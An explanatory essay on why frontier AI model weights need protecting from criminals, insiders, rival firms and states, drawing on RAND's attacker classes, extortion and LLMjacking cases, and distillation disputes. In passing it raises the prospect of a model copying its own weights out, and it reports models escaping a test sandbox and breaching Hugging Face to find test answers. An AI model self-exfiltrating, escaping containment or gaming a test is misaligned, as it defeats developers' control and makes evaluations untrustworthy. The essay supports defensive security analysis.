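# Arguments for securing frontier AI model weights that do not rest on Chinese espionage

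## What model weights are and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software runs the words through a long series of calculations with these numbers to produce an answer. The weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Companies that build frontier models (models at least as capable as the best that exist at the time) mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Some developers instead publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. For all other models, the question is how hard to guard the weights and against whom. In the United States the usual answer is China, but criminal groups, rival companies, aggrieved employees and terrorist organisations might also want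 a copy, and an AI system might copy its own weights out of its developer's control. Each of these possibilities supports a separate argument for security, as does the concern that a dangerous capability will spread to more people, whoever they are.

### Why a copy is worth so much

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Someone who steals the weights gets the result of that spending without paying for it.

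Running a copy of a model costs far less than training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that output cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are pieces of words, and a thousand make about 750 words). At that rate, the reported price of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A thief also needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

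Developers protect a hosted model partly with filters and monitoring that check users' requests and the model's responses, and partly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The filters run on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy comes without them. The copy keeps the trained refusals, but they are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred training examples to get a similar result, and Qi and colleagues found that further training even on harmless data weakens the safeguards. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the $200 figure is not a guide to what this would cost for a current frontier model.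 But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by AI scientists from several countries, still describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is one protection that survives theft, because the model never learns the material and every copy lacks it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such filtering as useful for making open-weight models that lack harmful abilities and resist attempts to retrain them for harm. It adds that filtering errors and the scale of the data remain problems.

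Developers also can't recall a stolen copy. If they find a flaw in a model they host, they can patch it, restrict it or switch it off, but those changes don't affect a copy on somebody else's machine. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version at scale. If the copy ends up on the open internet, the effect is the same as if the developer had published it, and RAND observes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value.

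Besides weights, AI companies have algorithmic insights worth stealing, meaning the techniques and know-how for building a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Someone with a weight file can immediately run the model or retrain it without doing any research. Insights carry over from one generation of models to the next, so in some respects they are more valuable, but only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use them. A criminal or terrorist group with no research staff therefore gets far more from the weights, while a rival laboratory or a state with its own AI industry might prefer the insights.

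Weights are also easier to protect than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. They can run to terabytes, which makes a transfer easier to notice or block, and few people need to read the whole file for their work.

### Account misuse and distillation

Someone can misuse a model without stealing its weights, by opening an account or breaking into someone else's and asking the hosted model for help with a crime. The developer still holds the weights, so its filters apply, and it can read the logs and close the account. For this reason, RAND excludes misuse of legitimate access from its study, treating it as an important but separate problem.

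Some developers blur this line a little by letting customers retrain a hosted model for their own purposes. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove the protections from a closed model. They never held a copy of the model, though, and the developer could have withdrawn the service at any time.

Distillation is harder to classify. A distiller sends a model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The result is a new set of weights that imitates the original, usually imperfectly, and the distiller has to pay for the training. RAND counts distillation as a way of stealing weights because its report covers "mimicry" as well as copying. It lists distillation next to model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the actual weights from the model's responses. The experts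 RAND consulted gave even the best-resourced state operations only a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with either method. They gave criminal groups a 20 to 40 percent chance with distillation and no more than 20 percent with extraction. Those estimates are from 2024, and RAND noted that both methods could change very rapidly.

Securing the servers that hold the weights does not prevent distillation, which works by sending the model ordinary queries. A company whose model has been distilled has reason to monitor its accounts and limit queries, but the incident alone does not show how secure its weights are.

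### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the later work on weight theft uses terms from the 2024 RAND study. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts: 14 current employees of frontier AI companies, four independent AI specialists who had worked at such companies, six government national security staff, six people from the information security industry and two specialists in insider threats. With the experts' help, the team sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights. They estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector, and defined five levels of protection to match. The vectors fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

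The five classes look like this:

| Class | People, time and starting position | Budget | Who falls into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, no infrastructure | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, own hacking infrastructure | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
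| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, major infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, state resources | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
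| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, state infrastructure | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations and are defined without regard to nationality. Each class has all the capacities of the ones below it, and RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum.

OC3 includes most of the thieves in the non-China arguments, among them ransomware gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and researchers who have fallen out with management. They have little in common as attackers. A researcher, for example, may have the access that a ransomware gang lacks, but no particular skill. RAND groups them because a robust defence against any of them takes a comparable investment, though it concedes that the specific measures overlap only in part. Its definitions also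 describe only human attackers, so a model that copies itself out has no separate category.

The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the classes of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL2 most professional opportunists, and one at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers, and SL5 their top-priority ones. The levels don't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Some of the measures at the top of the scale did not yet exist in workable form when RAND published the study. RAND intended the levels as rough benchmarks for security teams, and explicitly not as a compliance standard.

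A feasibility score from 1 to 5 links the classes to the levels. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of succeeding at a given attack, a score of 5 means more than 80 percent, and the scores between rise in steps of 20 points. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. By these scores, a crime syndicate is about as good at bribing an employee as an ordinary state operation is. Placing an agent on the staff through a job application scores only 1 for OC3 but 5 for OC5. A defence against a particular attack belongs to the lowest level whose matching class scores above 1 for that attack. RAND counts eight attacks in its text that are probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, although its published table shows nine.

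These scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they overstate the danger to a developer that has spent seriously on security. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the thief a step closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. OC3 is a mixed class, and its score for each attack is based on whichever member is best at that attack, so the class looks more capable than any one of its members.

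Other considerations raise the estimate. Each score covers a single operation, and attackers can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, give about a two in three chance that at least one succeeds. RAND also assumes that states have methods nobody has described publicly.

The scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates for criminals are better supported than those for major states. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their answers about bribery, extortion and other human methods varied widely.

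Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five classes when they extended the framework to algorithmic insights, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses them as a reference point for open-weight models.

### The public record of weight theft

In 2024 RAND identified at least one known case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of a model among the most capable of its time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and the press reports RAND cites describe both cases as leaks.

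Weights do not seem to have been the target of a prominent breach in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models were looking for the answers to the test. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but the article mentions no stolen weights. Still, the incident makes RAND's scores look dated, because the models found and exploited a software flaw that nobody had reported. In 2024, RAND gave an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of doing that. If attackers with small budgets can use such models, the gap between the lower and higher classes may be narrower than the table suggests.

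So short a list should give little comfort about states. Advanced intrusions mostly go on for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Criminals who steal in order to extort or sell eventually have to tell somebody what they have, so an absence of public reports is somewhat better evidence about them than about states. But it doesn't provide a rate for forecasting thefts by either group. The China argument and its alternatives therefore both have to rely on estimates of what attackers could do and on what they have done to other targets.

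Two disagreements remain about the alternative arguments. The first is whether they require any additional defences. A company that can keep out the Chinese state may already keep out everyone else, in which case the other arguments would add nothing. But insiders and models that copy themselves may call for measures that a defence against foreign hackers would leave out. The second is whether the alternatives are as persuasive, since a sound argument can still convince fewer policymakers than the one about China does.

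## The argument from Chinese espionage

According to the China-espionage argument, developers must guard model weights because the Chinese government, or somebody working for it, will otherwise steal them. Its premise is that frontier models will help determine which country has the stronger military and economy. China wants that advantage, and it has the hackers to steal a model and the computers to run one. A state can also mount attacks that no criminal gang can, so security that stops only gangs would not stop the most dangerous thief. Developers should therefore build their defences against states, probably with government help.

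### What China would gain

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says, "Frontier AI will shape the future military balance." It argues that a government could put a new model to military use within weeks if the model were, for example, better at finding software flaws or steering swarms of drones. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can, on its own, find vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. Anthropic released this model only to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese laboratory had built it first, Anthropic says, the Communist Party could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. A thief who copied the weights before release would have had much the same opportunity.

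Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, made the wider claim to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, saying that American military, intelligence, economic and scientific leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier." Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants Washington to restrain, but people without that commercial interest hold the same view. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) warns in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that if China were first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), it could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power", and that it might get there through espionage.

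Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley applied the argument to weights in an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, which appears in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They write that stealing weights is less like stealing a blueprint than like stealing a finished product, and they expect Chinese hackers to be "highly motivated" to get past any protections the companies put up. They ask each company whether it can robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers, how many people have privileged access to the weights, and how many of those people are Chinese nationals.

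The evidence for the motive is good. The senators cite a Chinese national and former Google employee whom a jury convicted in 2026 of stealing proprietary information about the company's AI development. According to the Justice Department, Chinese policies to encourage a domestic AI industry motivated him. But their letter does not say that he took any weights.

Claims that China already has access to weights are harder to check. Arnold relies on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence can probably already reach critical intellectual property, including weights, at American laboratories. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said he was "90% sure" that both companies employ Chinese spies. He concluded that an American lead is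 worth little while China can steal it at any time. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian news report. Coxon offered no public evidence, but state intrusions rarely become public, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against him.

### Whether China could use a stolen model

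People who make the China argument also tend to say that China is short of computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts total American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. This shortage seems to undercut the claim that China could exploit stolen weights.

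China's shortage of chips mostly doesn't weaken the argument. Stealing a model avoids the need to train it, so a country short of chips has more to gain from theft than one with plenty. Chinese companies also already run models on a large scale. ByteDance's chatbot, for example, has about 380 million monthly users. The shortage would limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run at once, and therefore how much research or hacking it could do with them, but its security services could still use the model against selected targets.

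### What only a state can do

In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei said that authoritarian governments worried him most and that the Chinese Communist Party was "clearly the most capable threat" among them. Some of the attacks that Nevo and colleagues rated at RAND are probably feasible for states but not for criminals. Arnold gives an example of how exotic such methods can get. Gladstone's report describes an attack that reconstructs a small AI model's architecture from the power consumption of the hardware running it, and stronger attacks can pick up electromagnetic signals, sound or vibration.

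Arnold concludes that companies cannot be left to fend off a determined state alone. He compares the laboratories to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" and wants the government to treat the riskiest models accordingly, with audited data centres, security clearances for staff and a classification system that makes the models state secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. He also thinks this is urgent, because secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months.

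### Nevo's proposal for Security Level 5

Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which builds on the RAND study he led, gives the most detailed plan for stopping state attackers. It refers to "nation-state" attackers and never names China. Nevo estimates that if American security depended tomorrow on keeping hostile states out of AI systems, the country would still be years from being able to do it.

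Nevo doesn't expect the market to close the gap. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. If a foreign government planted a backdoor for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

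Nevo wants the White House to lead a two-to-three-year "sprint" across government. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help companies audit their code, and the Pentagon's research agency would develop ways to rewrite insecure software. Other agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware, trace the supply chain for components that a hostile state could compromise, and work out how to screen staff without slowing recruitment too much. Every quarter, government hackers would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials to attack important AI systems.

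The most expensive part is a new kind of data centre. Nevo says no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. He proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, and finally full-scale SL5 facilities. The government would own these, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Construction would cost tens of billions of dollars.

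Nevo does not ask companies to move every model into such a place. He wants "optionality", meaning that the tools should exist before anyone urgently needs them. Developers could keep working at their present speed until a model became important enough to move there. Amodei makes a looser request in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He calls for strong security standards to protect weights and for companies to work with the government against "major threat actors."

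### The dominance argument

Criminals, terrorists and rival companies might want the weights too. A common view is that securing the weights against them needs no separate argument, because whatever stops the strongest attacker also stops the weaker ones (the dominance argument). RAND's classes of attacker fit this well, since each class has all the capacities of the classes below it. If a state can do everything a gang can, a defence that defeats every attack by the state will defeat every attack by the gang.

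Another version of the argument is about priorities. If AI tools made hacking so easy that small groups could break into a frontier laboratory, states could break in too. States would be the greater worry, so small groups would still not be the main concern.

The first version is sound as long as somebody builds the state-level defence. A developer that is years away from SL5 can't rely on it to keep out a ransomware gang this year. The reasoning also assumes that every threat is a weaker form of the state threat, which is less obvious for an employee who already has access or for a model that copies itself out. The version about priorities further assumes that states would do the most harm with what they stole, but a weaker attacker might be more willing to use a model for mass murder.

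### Whether anyone can keep out a state

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage uses "security doomer" for someone who believes that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He rejects this view but fairly presents the case for it. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Iran took great care to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an operation that reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

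Trying to prevent espionage would also hinder research, because restricting access to a model makes it harder for some researchers to contribute. Brundage thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable for any one of them. The companies also could not require security clearances for everyone, because they depend on many non-citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimates, according to Antena 3, that 38 percent of the top AI specialists working in the United States are from China, slightly more than the American share. Excluding them could destroy much of the American lead that the security measures are meant to protect.

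In reply, Brundage proposes concentrating on the weights, because he doubts that companies can keep most algorithmic secrets. Few people need to handle the weights directly, and the files are so large that a data centre can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to leave. A popular service needs far more outgoing traffic than that, so Brundage also wants hardware and software at both ends of each cable that let through only approved kinds of data. Several people would have to sign off before any weights could leave.

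Brundage points out that strong security sometimes works. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect cryptographic keys whose theft could cost billions. Those keys are tiny and can be kept in a vault, but weights have to be on the chips that are running the model. Brundage hopes to solve this problem with confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, but he concedes that the available versions did not yet scale to full-size models.

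This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, especially when combined with Nevo's plan to develop the tools first and use them only where necessary. It is weaker against the claim that a top-priority state operation will always get in. Brundage has seen no argument that securing weights is impossible, but nobody has yet shown that they can be secured against such an operation.

### Distillation and Chinese research

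Another objection is that even if developers could secure their weights, Chinese companies could still catch up by distilling American models or by doing good research.

Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. That same month, OpenAI told members of the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

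Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). China's Ministry of Commerce denied the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (summarized in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

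In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness." Some details look wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how much the models improved. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", though the company could not quantify them precisely. Chinese firms also have talented researchers, and 80,000 Hours credits DeepSeek with a real advance in getting more out of fewer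 chips.

The agencies recommend that companies immediately take three steps, which are to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence. None of these involves securing weights. Anthropic's *2028* likewise asks for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that distillation lets Chinese laboratories close the gap that export controls are supposed to preserve. So a policymaker who cares only about the race with China could reasonably put weight security third, after chip controls and action against distillation.

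Brundage thinks people exaggerate what distillation can do. He notes that DeepSeek's R1 was still worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it drew on them. Kimi K3's results have since weakened that argument. Still, 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests, so distillation has not closed the gap.

Distillation also requires access to the model's answers. A Chinese company can't easily distill a model that its developer uses only internally or shares with just a few partners, as with Mythos Preview, but a spy could copy the weights. Those may be the models most worth stealing, particularly if they speed up AI research. Stolen weights are also more valuable when the lead they would erase is longer. Anthropic hopes that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could extend the American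 lead to between 12 and 24 months. If they did, China would have a stronger reason to steal the weights than it has now.

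## Theft by criminals and rival companies

A criminal who steals a model's weights has to find a way to make money from them, such as demanding a ransom from the developer, selling the copy, or using it for hacking and fraud. A rival company might want the weights for its own products or research. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Banerjee doubts that some of these uses would be profitable, but he writes mainly about states, and some of his reasoning works differently for criminals.

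### Extortion

Extortion requires less skill and equipment than any other use of stolen model weights. A gang can threaten to publish a model without having the hardware to run it or engineers who understand it, as long as it can prove that it has the file. Banerjee doesn't include ransom in his list of motives, perhaps because he is thinking of theft by states.

Gangs already extort companies by stealing their AI models, though apparently not frontier developers. The Google Threat Intelligence Group described several cases from the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the victims were technology, healthcare and media companies on both sides of the Atlantic, and that the stolen material included their own AI models, code and prompts. One gang took a model and drug research from a healthcare organisation, then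 demanded money not to publish them. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026) describes another victim as a company that generates media with AI. Neither victim sounds like a frontier developer, so the cases are weak evidence of whether a gang could get through a frontier developer's defences. They do show that extortionists think a company might pay to keep its model private.

A developer would struggle to respond to a gang that stole a frontier model's weights and threatened to publish them unless it was paid. The developer could never confirm that the gang had deleted every copy, so paying might only delay publication. If the developer refused and the gang carried out its threat, anyone could download the model, including people with much worse intentions than making money.

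Some extortionists encrypt a model instead of copying it. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes a criminal operation that uses an AI agent to break into servers. In July the agent deployed ransomware that encrypts about 180 types of file, including saved copies of model weights. Michael Clark of Sysdig, the security company that found it, says that rebuilding an encrypted model can cost $75,000 to $500,000. A frontier model costs hundreds of times as much or more, so his figures suggest the expected victims are ordinary businesses.

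Clark advises companies to keep offline copies of their models, but for a frontier developer every backup is another copy to guard. RAND's list of attack routes includes less secure copies of sensitive data.

### Resale

A thief could also put a stolen model online and charge the public to use it. Banerjee thinks this would lose money. His example is Russia, which lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The thief might do better with an unreleased model, if it was among the best available for its price. But Banerjee expects that the developer would then release the model and undercut the thief, unless corporate bureaucracy delayed the release.

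Anyone publicly selling a stolen model would also risk exposure. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. If the developer suspected that somebody was selling its model, it could open an account with the seller and enter the phrase to check.

Banerjee's argument about price assumes that the thief pays for computing and competes for OpenAI's ordinary customers, but a criminal might do neither. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used a stolen access token to rent powerful AI chips at a victim's expense. A gang could also offer a version of the model with its refusals removed, which the developer doesn't sell. But a frontier model needs many chips at once, and a victim whose cloud bill soars is likely to cut the gang off. Banerjee's conclusion seems right about selling to the general public, but less certain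 about selling to a few criminals who would pay extra for an unrestricted model.

The thief could instead sell the weights themselves. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay more than $100 million, but he isn't sure the weights are worth that much. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, a buyer gains little by paying for frontier weights. He also assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence would be interested. If a gang stole weights and sold them to China, a defence designed around Chinese hackers would have missed the thieves. A gang might also sell to terrorists, who would probably have less money but more dangerous plans.

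A copied file is hard to sell because the buyer can't verify that the seller has kept no copy. In May 2026, for example, a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories, totaling some five gigabytes, stolen from the French AI developer Mistral for $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought within a week. In September another seller offered what looked like some of the same code. According to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026), at least four repository names appeared in both sets. Mistral found no evidence of a second break-in, so the new listing may have been a resale or a scam.

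### Source code thefts at Mistral and Microsoft

The Mistral theft is the closest recent case to a criminal theft of frontier weights. TeamPCP planted malicious code in TanStack, a free set of tools for building websites, and used it to collect developers' passwords and keys. TeamPCP said the stolen repositories included code for training and running models. Mistral said the attackers had reached only non-core repositories and had not touched its research environments. No account of the theft mentions weights. A two-terabyte weight file would be 400 times as large as everything TeamPCP took, and so harder to remove unnoticed.

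The nearest precedent at a much larger company is the theft of Microsoft source code by Lapsus$, a loose group whose known members included teenagers. In March 2022 the group published code for products including the search engine Bing. Microsoft said the attackers had compromised a single account with limited access. Lapsus$ often got in by stealing or buying employees' credentials, and it openly advertised for insiders willing to help. Its success shows that a group with modest resources can steal valuable intellectual property from one of the world's richest software companies.

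The leak of Microsoft's code doesn't show that the same group could have stolen model weights, which far fewer employees need to handle. On the other hand, Microsoft could say that the leak didn't put its customers at greater risk, because its security didn't depend on keeping the code secret. A frontier developer couldn't say the same about a model that helps people hack, because the model would work just as well for whoever had the copy.

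### Hacking, fraud and LLMjacking

Criminals can use AI models to write malicious software, look for flaws in other people's systems and run scams. Banerjee lists removing safeguards among the reasons to steal a model. His argument about prices doesn't apply here, because a gang that makes money by hacking can use the model itself and doesn't have to sell it. The model just has to be good enough to increase the gang's income.

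So far, criminals have mostly stolen access to models. In May 2024 researchers at Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for this, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). An attacker breaks into a company's cloud account, or steals the key that its software uses to reach an AI model, and runs the model at the company's expense. Jamie Collier of Google said his team had seen only a handful of cases at the start of 2026 but was now seeing a real ecosystem.

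Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) explains how the trade works, based on research by Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant. One group breaks into companies, and another runs an "LLM mixer", which pools the stolen access and sells subscriptions. A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled the keys.

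Google's researchers found other sellers offering even larger discounts, of up to 97 percent, on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to a September 2026 Financial Times report summarized in ITHome's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%*. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. Demand seems to be growing, since SecurityBrief reports that Google found average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Okta, a company that manages logins, found that some sellers get access by exploiting free sign-up offers and credits for start-ups rather than by breaking in, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*.

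Researchers at the security company Symantec observed the same demand by setting up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that most were scans for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an AI agent. The agent was supposed to run for up to 100,000 steps, finding targets, stealing databases and installing cryptocurrency miners without asking a human for approval.

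One operator can scan from many addresses, so the number of requests doesn't show how many criminals were involved. More importantly, the honeypot and the market in stolen accounts show that criminals want to use models, but not that anybody is trying to steal weights. They may also show that criminals have an easier option than weight theft. Someone who buys a stolen account gets a current model on hardware that somebody else pays for, while someone who steals weights has to find the hardware and gets a model that never improves. The security company ReliaQuest reviewed criminal forums for *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* and found that most users preferred to get more out of existing models and tools, which were cheaper, faster and more reliable than building their own.

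Using a model through an account exposes criminals to monitoring by the AI company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and fraud. The operators who contacted Symantec's decoy also had to wrap their requests in a jailbreak, which is instructions meant to stop a model from refusing. With a stolen copy of the model, they could have removed the refusals and avoided the monitoring.

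Criminals could also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals instead of stealing a closed one. SiliconANGLE reports that a group Google links to Chinese espionage is suspected of installing open-weight models on hacked cloud servers, where AI companies can't see the group's prompts. A criminal gang could do the same. Stealing weights for hacking or fraud makes sense mainly when the closed model is much better than the open ones and accounts are hard to get or quickly blocked. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, nearly fits that description, although a gang might still find it easier to steal a partner's login.

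Better monitoring could make weight theft more attractive to criminals. If AI companies closed gangs' accounts much faster, the gangs would have more reason to want a model that nobody could switch off.

### Commercial advantage

A rival company with plenty of chips and engineers could put stolen weights to better use than a gang could. But a legitimate business also has more to lose. If it sold the copied model openly, the original developer might recognize it, perhaps with the passphrase Banerjee describes, and sue. Banerjee also thinks the weights would reveal the architecture but little else that could help a rival build its own models, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents that contained its secrets.

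Distillation carries less risk than stealing weights, and companies already do it. Google (2026) said in February that private companies all over the world were frequently trying to copy its models by querying them, and called this a type of corporate espionage. One campaign used more than 100 million prompts, according to ITmedia. Google had not observed direct attacks on frontier models by state hacking groups.

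The companies publicly accused of the largest campaigns are mostly Chinese. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers one set of accusations. A policymaker could reasonably treat those cases as part of the China argument, which makes the purely commercial argument look weaker. Google's reference to companies all over the world suggests that the commercial argument still has some support, but Google gave no breakdown by country.

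Stolen weights would be worth most to a rival that used them in secret. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, available only inside the company, that makes AI research five times as fast. A competitor that stole it could speed up its own research without selling the model. It could also generate as much training data as its hardware allowed, and OpenAI couldn't stop it by closing an account. Banerjee makes this point about countries that are behind in AI, but it applies equally to companies. Hiring a rival's employee who brings secrets along may still be a cheaper way to catch up than stealing weights.

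### Many attempts by weak attackers

A frontier developer will probably stop most criminal attacks, but it may face a great many of them. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that all of 20 attempts fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

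1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

On these invented figures, 20 weak attackers would be more dangerous than one strong attacker with an even chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent, because they face the same defences. There might be a one-in-five chance that the developer has a serious weakness, in which case each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success. Otherwise, every attempt fails. An attempt still succeeds 5 percent of the time on average, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls to about 20 percent, because further attempts don't help the gangs if there is no weakness.

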